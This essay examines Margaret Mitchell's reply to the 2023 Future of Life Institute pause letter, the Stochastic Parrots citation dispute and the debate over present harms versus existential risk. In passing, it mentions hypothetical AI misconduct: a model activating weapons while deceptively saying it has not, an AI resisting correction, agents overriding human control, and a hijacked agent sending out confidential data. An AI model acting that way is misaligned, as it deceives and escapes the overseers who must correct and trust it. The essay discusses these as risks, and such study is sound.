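# Margaret Mitchell's reply to the 2023 AI pause letter: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege"

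## The letter, the paper it cited and what Mitchell said

The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell said of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Reuters published the remark on 31 March 2023 in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, a news story about researchers who objected to being cited in the letter. In this debate, active harms are injuries that AI systems already in use cause to people, such as discrimination, wrongful decisions, fraud and exploited labour. Mitchell complained that the people behind the letter had passed over these harms in favour of more speculative dangers.

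The letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute (FLI) is a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from what it calls extreme large-scale risks. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. FLI called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, while AI research in general could continue. FLI also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, auditing, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research.

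OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, rivals hurried out similar products, and in March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4. That release prompted the letter, according to eNCA's *Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics*, an Agence France-Presse report. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and FLI replied that the point was now. The first signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter had more than 1,800 signatures when Reuters ran its story and 27,565 by 5 May.

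### Mitchell and the Stochastic Parrots paper

Mitchell had founded Google's Ethical AI team and led it with Timnit Gebru. According to TIME, the two say that Google forced them out after they wrote a paper critical of large language models. Google says it fired Mitchell for violating its code of conduct and that Gebru resigned. Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that develops open-source AI, in August 2021, according to Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* (2021). She was its chief ethics scientist when she spoke to Reuters and still held that title in 2026, when she gave a keynote on recommender systems, *Curating Minds*.

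Mitchell works in AI ethics, while the people behind the letter mostly belong to an overlapping field, AI safety. AI ethics grew out of work on biased algorithms and focuses on fairness, accountability and present harms. AI safety focuses on systems that misbehave or can't be controlled, and on catastrophe, up to human extinction. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the picture of two opposed camps a caricature, and note that the tension had existed for several years before the pause letter drew attention to it.

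FLI cited the paper over which Mitchell says she lost her job. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big, considering systems up to GPT-3 and Google's Switch-C. They argued that training harms the environment and that the harm falls first on people who gain least from the technology. They cited an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one training procedure, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They also argued that text scraped from the web over-represents dominant views, and that developers gather more of it than anyone can document. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by probability) because it learns which words tend to follow which, without access to meaning. Readers supply the meaning, they argued, and so take fluent text for the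 words of someone accountable for it. As an example of the possible harm, they described how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

The paper lists its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", affiliated with "The Aether", and FLI's footnote credits "Shmitchell, S." In slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) gives Mitchell's real name and credits seven people in all, three of whom do not appear on the published paper. So when the other four replied to FLI, they signed as the paper's "listed authors".

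### The quarrel over the citation

FLI cited the paper to support the letter's opening sentence, which begins, "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The footnote to that sentence lists 12 works. The Stochastic Parrots paper comes first only because the list is alphabetical and the paper is listed under Bender. The other works include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark's own *Life 3.0* and a survey of the social harms of language models.

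Gebru objected on 30 March in a tweet that ForkLog's *Experts criticise plan to pause AI research* reproduces. She said a main point of the paper was that claiming language models have "human-competitive intelligence" is itself one of the models' biggest harms. She complained that the people behind the letter "basically say the opposite of what we say" and still cite the paper. In response, Tegmark told Reuters, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He added that a citation did not mean that the researchers endorsed the letter or that FLI endorsed everything they thought.

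Gebru objected to the sentence itself. Tegmark's rule would clear FLI if she had objected instead to looking like a supporter of the pause. The citation fails the test Tegmark proposed, since at least one of the paper's lead authors publicly rejected the claim FLI had attached her name to.

In *Open Letter, Closed Minds*, the political scientist Gellers (2023) offers a better defence of FLI than its president did. He points out that virtually every AI ethicist would agree that AI systems pose profound risks, so the dispute is only about the phrase "human-competitive intelligence", and he finds that dispute "nit-picky". He has a point about the overlap. Bender and colleagues wrote that applications built to mimic humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms", and they raised the idea of watermarking synthetic text two years before FLI asked for it. Gebru's "opposite" is also too strong,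 because that phrase does not occur in Bender and colleagues' paper, and the paper's warnings about hype are only one part of its argument.

Still, the phrase matters because it ties the risk to the machine's intelligence. In the paper, much of the risk comes from people crediting a machine with understanding that it lacks, and the rest (the carbon emissions, the biased data) does not depend on intelligence. FLI also applied the phrase to current systems, stating in the letter's next paragraph that they were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". The paper would have supported a sentence about the risks of large language models that made no claim about how intelligent they are.

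The footnote also cites a paper co-written by Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, on how present-day AI could worsen other threats such as climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". According to a second version of the Reuters story, carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, she agreed with some of the letter's points but, like Gebru and her co-authors, objected to how FLI had cited her. Another researcher cited in the footnote, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, stood by the letter.

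### What Mitchell told Reuters

Mitchell made three points in the remarks Reuters printed, none of them about the citation. The last is the famous sentence about ignoring active harms.

She first said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that most researchers regard the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting system is, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold. This is a sensible kind of measure, because a lab can estimate the computation before a run starts but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. However, FLI named no figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 had taken. Elsewhere in the document, FLI described the pause as applying to models "larger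 than GPT-4", which made size a third criterion. Mitchell was right that the published letter was unclear on this point, though a regulator could have supplied the missing definition.

Her second point was that the letter treats "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and so asserts priorities, and a narrative about AI, that benefit FLI's supporters. Reuters did not report which supporters she meant or how they would benefit. The obvious candidate is Musk, who signed the letter, funds FLI through his foundation, and co-founded OpenAI before leaving on bad terms. Tegmark told Reuters that he found it "hilarious" that people suspected Musk of trying to slow a competitor, and that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. FLI says its staff wrote it in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Russell, and with the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and that the other signatories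 saw it only when asked to sign.

Mitchell's charge was about who benefits when public debate focuses on powerful future AI, but the points above only address who wrote the letter. A donor could benefit from that focus without having seen a draft. However, Reuters printed no evidence from Mitchell that anyone had benefited.

Mitchell's sentence on privilege claims that the people behind the letter ignore harms happening now, and that they can do so because the harms fall on others. The first claim is only partly fair to the text. FLI did ask whether machines should be allowed to "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", which was already a worry at the time, and it wanted liability and auditing. It also said in its FAQ that it was deeply concerned about present harms. But the letter itself doesn't mention discrimination, bias or the workers whose labour goes into these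 systems, omissions that a reader who had spent a career on those subjects would notice.

In the second claim, Mitchell uses the words "some of us" to count herself among the people who cannot ignore active harms. She did not explain to Reuters whom else she meant. In her interview with TIME, she complained of an insular mindset in the culture that creates AI, one that disproportionately excludes women and people of colour, and her remark to Reuters reads naturally in that light.

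### Where retellings go wrong

The shortened quotation, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege", is only a general reproach to comfortable people. It leaves out Mitchell's testimony that she belongs to a group that can't ignore those harms. Anyone who wants to argue with her should respond to the full sentence.

Reuters first described FLI as "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation", but later issued a correction saying the foundation is a major donor, not the primary one. The text at The Star still has the original wording, so the claim is worth checking before repeating it. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* puts the foundation's 2021 contribution at about €3.5 million and calls the foundation FLI's largest listed donor. This is compatible with the correction, because the largest single donor need not supply most of the money.

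Some coverage also confuses who the critics were. On the day the Reuters story appeared, the paper's four listed authors published a joint statement through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a research organisation that Gebru founded, arguing that regulation should deal with what companies are doing now. In *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, a TechCrunch story that other sites have reposted, Coldewey (2023) describes all four as working at DAIR and having been pushed out of Google. But Mitchell worked at Hugging Face, and Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major had written the paper at the University of Washington and were not Google employees. Margaret Mitchell is also confused with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and another well-known critic of claims about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control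 of its future. Melanie Mitchell did not write the Stochastic Parrots paper or make the remark about privilege.

The last slip concerns the word "longtermist", which Mitchell does not use in the Reuters story. It comes from the joint statement, which calls FLI a "longtermist organization". *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023), a post from the same day, includes the passage. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Critics often define it more harshly. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes it as the idea that far-future effects should outweigh present concerns in decisions, so that lowering the chance of extinction takes priority over, say, building a hospital.

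A longtermist in the first sense can consistently work on both biased software and extinction, while one in the second sense must put present harms second. The joint statement went further and called longtermism a dangerous ideology that "ignores the actual harms" of AI systems in use. Mitchell signed it, so people who attribute the word to her are right about her opinion, although they cite the wrong text. Gellers reports that Mark Brakel, FLI's policy director, denied that the institute was longtermist at all.

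## The case for putting present harms first

Mitchell gave Reuters only a few sentences. She and her three co-authors made the fuller argument in their joint statement.

### What the joint statement argued

In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the four attributed the harms of "so-called AI" to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They therefore wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

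This is also why they objected to the pause letter's phrase "powerful digital minds". They argued that describing software as a mind exaggerates what it can do and lures people into trusting its output. They also said it "misattributes agency" (quoted in Axbom, 2023), because accountability belongs to the builders, not to the things they build. Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice. If everyone concludes that "the AI made a mistake", nobody asks why a company released it for that use, or what testing the company did first.

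PC Gamer reprints the three dangers they considered most pressing: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" to make products that profit a few companies; a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes public information; and the concentration of power in a few hands. Noema's *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* reports that companies recruit data workers from impoverished populations and pay some of them as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. One of its writers is a former Amazon delivery driver who worked under quotas set by automated systems.

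According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with "a number of recommendations" in FLI's letter, such as watermarking and other ways to tell real media from synthetic, and agreed that it was "indeed time to act". But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good proposals.

They also disliked FLI's framing. FLI wanted institutions to help society cope with the disruption AI would cause. The four replied that the race towards larger systems was a set of decisions "driven by the profit motive", and that nobody else had a duty to adjust to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals". On this view, a pause would slow the race but still let the companies running it decide its direction. That is a little hard on FLI, which had asked for legal liability and outside audits that would place responsibility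 on companies. The criticism is fairer on labour, where FLI had proposed nothing.

### The argument, tested on a wrongful arrest

Mitchell never set out her case as a formal argument, but its steps appear in her remarks, in the joint statement and in what like-minded critics said that spring:

1. AI systems are harming identifiable people now.
2. Public attention and regulators' time are limited.
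3. FLI directed both towards systems that did not exist.
4. This benefits the people who build or fund AI.
5. Only people who don't bear the present harms can afford to set them aside.

The conclusion is that present harms should come first. A real case helps to show which steps are solid.

On 9 January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home and in front of his wife and two young daughters. Face recognition software had matched an old driver's licence photo of him to a security-camera image of a man stealing watches from a shop. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, the police held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors dropped the case. Williams sued in 2021, and in June 2024 the city agreed in a settlement to pay him $300,000 and to stop making arrests based on a face recognition match alone.

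Williams is an identifiable person whom an AI system helped to harm. His case also fits the joint statement's account of responsibility. The software produced a wrong guess, but detectives chose to treat it as an identification, and their department had no rule to stop them. Four months after the pause letter, Mitchell listed examples of AI harm for members of Congress. Her first was people believing a system's output, which she said can be critical to someone's life in legal settings, among others.

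The claim about limited attention is harder to establish. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that the focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Williams did suffer from official neglect. He needed a lawsuit and more than four years to change one police department's rules, and Congress passed no law on police face recognition in that time. But more than three of those years came before the pause letter, when few politicians were thinking about extinction, so legislators can neglect a harm even when long-term risks aren't distracting them.

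The third step accurately describes what FLI emphasised. In its letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), FLI asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that FLI concentrated on speculative threats and proposed nothing to reduce the harms of existing tools, according to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023). The harms they had in mind were misinformation spread by careless use, the unpaid use of artists' and writers' work, and security failures such as leaks of personal data.

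"Nothing" is an overstatement, since liability for harm caused by AI could have helped someone in Williams's position. But the moratorium would not have helped him, because the software in Detroit was a narrow tool that predated GPT-4 by years. Nobody can repeat this step of the argument today in its 2023 form, because labs have since built systems far more powerful than GPT-4.

Critics offered two accounts of how the letter would benefit the industry. Bender thought it was advertising. In a tweet quoted in Tech Policy Press' *AI researchers, executives call for pause on training new systems*, she called several of FLI's questions "unhinged AI hype, helping those building this stuff sell it". Customers who hear that a product may soon outsmart humanity also hear that it is powerful. Data & Society, a research institute, was more concerned with who would write the rules. In *AI Harms Are Already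 Here* (2023), it granted that some signatories had good intentions but said they had fallen into the trap of letting the industry set its own benchmarks.

Neither account is convincing on its own. FLI was asking companies to stop training their most valuable products, which was unlikely to help them sell, and it wanted governments to step in if the companies refused. There is also no sign that the makers of face recognition software gained from the letter. But Mitchell's side doesn't need either account. If attention is limited and FLI directed it at the wrong problem, people like Williams lose out whether or not anyone profits.

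### Two meanings of "privilege"

The last step contains Mitchell's famous word, which can mean two things.

On the more natural reading, privilege is about who is exposed to harm. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many face recognition algorithms produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. A white professor could therefore put off the problem at less personal risk than Williams could.

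But being exposed to a harm doesn't make it the larger harm. Someone who runs a high risk of wrongful arrest would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, so she has reason to care about both. How she should rank them depends on how likely and how bad each one is, and her exposure to wrongful arrest isn't evidence about the catastrophe. Exposure does give her a complaint against someone in particular. Detroit's police wronged Williams, and an available rule would have prevented it. That is a good reason not to ignore such harms, which is all Mitchell literally asks for, but a weaker reason to always deal with them first.

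On the other reading, privilege is about who is well placed to recognise harm. Mitchell argued this on 26 July 2023 in *Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell*, a statement for a discussion with House Democrats. She said "the critical ingredient is life experience" when identifying current and future harms and judging their seriousness. People whom society and technology have already harmed are "often the best equipped" to see the same harms coming. She gave examples that people who benefit from them could easily miss. An image generator may tend to put white men in the centre of the picture, and a language model may link women too closely with the word "smile".

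If Mitchell is right, a team without such people will make worse products and won't know it. Her claim is about knowledge as well as fairness, and developers can act on it by changing whom they hire and consult.

Experience of old harms may not reveal new kinds. Nobody has lived through the loss of control over an AI system that could resist correction, so nobody can recognise the early signs from memory. Mitchell's statement allows for this. She said that anticipating risks takes foresight, which she treated as a separate skill that some people have more of than others. She later gave the US Senate a chart for practising it. Developers list the intended and unintended users of a system, do the same for the people it affects, then work through what could happen to each group in intended and unintended uses. An engineer could use the chart to think about a danger that no one has yet met, but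 someone would still have to imagine the right unintended use.

### Others who made the case in 2023

On 8 May 2023, 16 women and non-binary people who work on technology and human rights published Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023). The signatories include Gebru but not Mitchell. They were responding to coverage of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google and was warning about the dangers of digital intelligence. Asked on CNN about earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru, Hinton had said her concerns were not as "existential" as his.

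The signatories rejected the idea that "only wealthy white men get to decide what constitutes an existential threat". They wrote that present risks are existential for refugees who lose the right to asylum because of racism in border management. Hinton used "existential" to mean a threat to humanity as a whole, so this doesn't refute his comparison. They make a better point about how privilege affects whose warnings journalists seek out. The signatories said that they had lost work for raising concerns about technology, and in some cases gone into exile, while a former Google executive could get a hearing from policymakers within days.

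A month later, researchers at FAccT, the leading academic conference on fairness in AI, issued a much calmer statement. "We already have tools to help build a safer technological future," they told policymakers, pointing to years of research on how to design, audit and resist AI systems. More than 250 people signed, including Gebru, Kapoor, Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to President Biden. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also signed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two hostile camps. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Nelson cited an expert group she belonged to, which held that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention". Mitchell's name doesn't appear here either.

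FAccT's emphasis on existing tools suggests a better argument for putting present harms first than the one about scarce attention. Governments can act today on a known harm with a known remedy, without first settling what future systems will be like. Civil society groups made this case in AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, arguing that the evidence of harm already justified mandatory transparency and testing. The argument doesn't depend on showing that talk of extinction is a distraction.

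### Mitchell's position from 2024 to 2026

The joint statement gives some support to reading Mitchell's sentence as a dismissal of all future risk. In it, she and her co-authors called the powerful digital minds "imaginary" and the AI apocalypse "fantasized". Her later work is much harder to read that way.

In *Oversight of AI*, written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, Mitchell (2024) acknowledged a divide over whether to prioritise current harms or long-term existential risk, but wrote, "I believe the solutions are largely the same." She based this on how training data shapes a model's behaviour. A model trained on data that includes pictures of children can probably generate pictures of children. Similarly, she argued, it "does not have to be a surprise" if a model causes worldwide existential harm, for instance by activating weapons while deceptively explaining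 that it has not. Both outcomes are most likely when the training data contains something similar. She therefore proposed controlled experiments on which data leads to which behaviour, repeated step by step as models grow.

She also wanted companies to document foreseeable risks before they build a system, and to use what they learn to decide whether to build it "at all". She asked for better protection for whistleblowers and some means of redress for people AI has harmed. Williams had to go to court for redress.

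"Largely the same" is accurate for audits, documentation and whistleblowing, which would help against both a biased hiring tool and a dangerous weapons system. It is less convincing for training data. Developers also train models by rewarding them for results, and a model can learn to do things that no document in its data describes. Mitchell noted that researchers disagree about whether models can behave in ways that have no counterpart in their data. If they can, inspecting the data will miss some of the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers.

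Five months later she went further and opposed a whole class of systems. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ranked AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks with little human input, by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, the program only displays what a model has written. At successively higher levels, the model chooses which part of the program runs next, then which tools to use and how, and then whether to continue a series of steps. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

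Mitchell and her colleagues found that the more control people give an agent, the greater the risks to people, and that the most worrying risks are to safety, including loss of life. For example, an outsider might hijack an agent and have it send out confidential data, then use that data to ruin its owner or find more victims. They argued that an agent with complete freedom to create and run code could override human control. They would accept agents that leave people some control, but said developers should not build fully autonomous ones.

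This position has much in common with the pause letter. Mitchell was now asking developers not to build something because of what it might do, and loss of human control was among her reasons. But FLI wanted to limit how powerful AI systems are, while Mitchell and her colleagues wanted to limit how much people let them do. Their proposal doesn't require anyone to believe in digital minds, and they doubted that AI agents have genuine agency at all. Like the joint statement, it keeps responsibility with the people who decide to hand over control.

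Their line is not perfectly clear, however. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Mitchell's employer, Hugging Face, distributes SmolAgents, a toolkit for building agents. She explained in a 2025 interview, All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, that it uses a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what the code can reach. She presumably accepts agents in a good sandbox, but the definition doesn't settle how leaky a sandbox can be before the agent inside counts as fully autonomous.

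In the same interview she described her reaction to Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up released shortly after the paper came out and advertised as fully autonomous. "Manus just did all that!" she said, referring to the worrying developments she had written about. When an audience member asked whether bias, her older subject, had been solved, she said that it had not, and that people "don't care as much anymore".

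In March 2026 Mitchell returned to the phrase that had made her 2021 paper famous, in an essay titled "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical LessWrong article, she distinguishes language models from "AI systems", which she says the phrase does not describe. She also defends the phrase as a guard against treating AI as human, because people tend to assume that fluent language has a humanlike intelligence behind it. The critic agrees that this is a real trap, but replies that the claim that language models can't reason has to "stand or fall on its own". The critic is right, but this matters less to Mitchell's case than it might seem, because a company is answerable for what it releases whether or not the product can reason.

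## How the letter's organisers and supporters answered

In reply to Mitchell, the pause letter's organisers and supporters said that the letter had not ignored present harms, that extinction would be worse than any of them, and that nobody has to choose between the two problems.

### What the letter said about present harms

Two of the four main questions in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter concern harms that were already under way or close, namely propaganda and the automation of jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". Several of FLI's requests would also have helped with such harms. Besides liability and auditing, FLI asked for watermarks, records of where content comes from, and institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy". It also wanted labs to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy.

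FLI left out discrimination, the treatment of workers, surveillance and the environmental harm from training models. Propaganda and automation, which it did include, could affect almost anyone, including the professors and executives who signed. The omitted harms fall mostly on particular groups, such as people whom face recognition software often misidentifies. This difference supports Mitchell's point about privilege better than her use of the word "ignoring".

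In its FAQ of 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination and bias, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, effects on labour, weaponisation and environmental damage, but again did not mention surveillance. It said that these harms and the larger risks "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It also pointed to work it had supported, including the EU's AI Act, action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI, and arms control for autonomous weapons.

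The FAQ is good evidence of what FLI believed, and FLI's support for those measures is better evidence because it took more effort than writing a sentence. But the letter people signed did not mention discrimination, and FLI notes at the top of the FAQ that its answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. FLI also says it will keep updating the FAQ, so some of the wording may have been written after the date shown.

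Mitchell's charge is wrong about misinformation and jobs, but right about several of the harms she had spent her career on. FLI could have mentioned discrimination in one clause, and it included a closing paragraph about enjoying a long "AI summer". Still, a two-page letter can't cover everything, and leaving a subject out isn't the same as not caring about it. The charge is unfair if she meant it to describe everything FLI did.

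Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work FLI had also cited, doubted that Elon Musk was concerned even about propaganda, which the letter did warn about. She told Reuters it was "pretty rich" for him to sign such a warning, given a reported rise in misinformation on Twitter after he bought it. Twitter was also about to charge researchers for its data, and she said changes there had already affected her lab's work on misinformation. Her complaint about Musk is fair, but it doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

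### The argument that extinction comes first

On 1 June 2023, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, appeared on a US news programme with Yoshua Bengio and Tawana Petty, director of policy at the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory AI. Petty talked about discrimination by medical algorithms, police surveillance of protesters and the false arrests in Detroit. She complained that the mostly white men now warning about the future had not listened to the women who raised such problems years earlier. The presenter asked Tegmark whether talk of extinction distracted from these problems.

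In the transcript of Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence "Godfathers" Call for Regulation*, Tegmark said he strongly supported everything Petty had said. He compared choosing between the risks to abandoning cancer prevention because it distracts from stroke prevention. He said humanity might lose control of its future within years, and that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

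Geoffrey Hinton told Rolling Stone that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". In the same sentence, he said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently" (*These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI*, Rolling Stone India, 2023).

Critics still quote both men without these qualifications. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, quotes Tegmark's line about extinction but omits his support for Petty, and it cuts Hinton's sentence off before the part about urgency. These cuts matter because neither man said that present harms could wait. Silva and Oduro also object that whoever defines "catastrophe" decides whose suffering counts as one, and this objection holds even when both men are quoted in full. They argue that harm to Black people has been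 catastrophic, but that the AI safety movement doesn't treat it as existential because it falls on one part of humanity.

Taken literally, Tegmark's line is false, because an unjust arrest matters to the person in the cell whatever happens to humanity 20 years later. The more defensible version is that extinction would be a far larger loss and would end any chance of putting other wrongs right. John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had used much the same argument in 2022 to explain his magazine's focus on threats such as nuclear war and climate change. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) reprints his remark that if we neglect the existential issues, "there won't be a civilization" in which the others can play out. The argument isn't specific to AI, so anyone who accepts it still has to show that AI is an existential threat. Mecklin noted that experts disagreed about whether machine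 superintelligence would ever arrive.

### Expected loss, with numbers

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a reason to act even if catastrophe is unlikely, telling Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which look improbable but would be devastating. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, explain the reasoning behind this view, which they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The expected loss from a disaster is its severity multiplied by its probability, so if the disaster is bad enough, even a small cut in its probability avoids a large expected loss.

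Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive, and a safety programme would remove a tenth of that risk. On average, the programme saves 8 billion × 1/100 × 1/10, or 8 million lives. Now suppose that the same money could instead fix biased hospital software and would be certain to save 10,000 lives. The safety programme wins easily, but these numbers are invented, and the result changes when they do:

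| Chance of extinction without the programme | Share of that risk the programme removes | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 8,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 800 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 | none | 0 |

Only the first row beats the hospital programme. Longtermism changes the second row: if we also count a trillion future lives that extinction would prevent, it rises to about 100,000, and the safety programme beats the hospital programme there too. At a probability of 1 in 100, the argument can succeed without counting anyone who isn't yet alive. Mitchell and her co-authors attacked FLI's longtermism, but someone who rejects longtermism entirely could still put extinction first.

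Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) over the coming century. The estimate covers a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. It is one informed person's judgement, because nobody can calculate the probability from past cases.

People discuss the share of risk removed much less, although it matters just as much. The argument shows that extinction is a bigger problem than biased software, but a government has to choose between actions. FLI admitted in its FAQ that the measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped a pause would give rival companies time to coordinate and help build political will. In a clip that Democracy Now! played before the discussion, Hinton, who also feared extinction, said he thought "stopping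 development is infeasible". If he was right, a pause would belong near the bottom of the table, however large the danger. He did think countries might cooperate against the threat in other ways, as they do over nuclear weapons.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's AI ethics team until Musk took over, told Rolling Stone that people who worry about AI doom tend not to suffer structural inequality, because they are wealthy enough, white enough or male enough "to get out of it". Such privilege may explain why some people notice one danger before another, but wealth wouldn't save anyone from extinction. Preventing extinction would also protect the people AI already harms, though it would do nothing about what they suffer in the meantime.

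### The argument that the choice is false

Tegmark's comparison with cancer and stroke supports working on both problems, but it doesn't show how a government should divide its money between them. Cancer and stroke compete for research funds too, but both kill people every year, so officials can compare their death rates, which they can't do with an extinction that hasn't happened.

Bengio gave a stronger reason on the same programme. He said that regulation would help with all the risks of AI, and that AI which destabilised democracy would also weaken our ability to deal with existential threats. On this view, reducing a present harm can also reduce the risk of extinction. Mitchell reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in 2024, when she told the Senate that the solutions to both largely overlap.

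Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worked out this idea in detail a year before the pause letter. They borrow Ord's concept of an existential risk factor, something that may not destroy humanity by itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could push countries to use nuclear or biological weapons. They argue that AI systems already in use can be risk factors too.

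One pathway that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe runs from social media to a worse pandemic. Platforms make money from advertising, so they build recommender systems that keep people scrolling by promoting emotional content, often content that makes people angry, and by showing users what fits the views they already hold. People become more polarised and false stories spread more easily, which reduces trust in public institutions. If a dangerous virus then appears, containing it depends on millions of people agreeing to quarantine, wear masks and get vaccinated. Fewer of them agree if they distrust whoever is asking, so the virus spreads further. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the false claims about vaccines that circulated during the COVID-19 pandemic, and worry about the same thing happening with a deadlier disease.

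Each step is plausible, but the two researchers don't quantify any of them, and one weak step would weaken the whole pathway. They don't show how much of the distrust comes from recommender systems and how much from politicians, or from institutions that deserve it, and they call their comparisons between pathways "highly uncertain". They have shown that present-day AI could raise existential risk, but not that the increase is large enough to act on.

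Two of their other pathways start from harms that FLI left out of its letter. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which counts as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, and training large models adds to climate change. FLI listed this paper in its first footnote but didn't use the paper's argument to include surveillance and carbon emissions in the letter.

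Reducing the harm AI does today does not always reduce existential risk. Stopping a hiring program from rejecting women, for example, would do very little to prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. If present harms counted only as risk factors, many of the injustices that concern Mitchell would be ignored. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen avoid this mistake by treating existential risk as an addition to the damage AI does today. But regulators must still deal with some harms for their own sake, using money they could have spent on something else. They do not have to choose between present harms and existential risk when they address misinformation and surveillance, but they do for much of the rest.

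Petty agreed that the two sides should work together. She added that people in AI ethics had never refused to cooperate, whereas companies had closed their ethics teams and dismissed the people who gave early warnings, including Gebru. Bengio objected to the suggestion that he had come late to the subject, citing his work on the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI. Petty replied that she had not meant to attack either man's record.

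### What FLI did next

In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Encode Justice, a youth movement of nearly 900 people, wrote to eight members of Congress. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) named algorithmic bias and the displacement of workers alongside loss of control, and rejected "the false choice" between present harms and future catastrophes. The groups proposed requiring a federal licence for developers of general-purpose AI, and of narrow AI for high-risk uses. Independent evaluators would test whether systems discriminated or could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and developers of advanced systems would have to show that those systems were fair and safe before releasing them.

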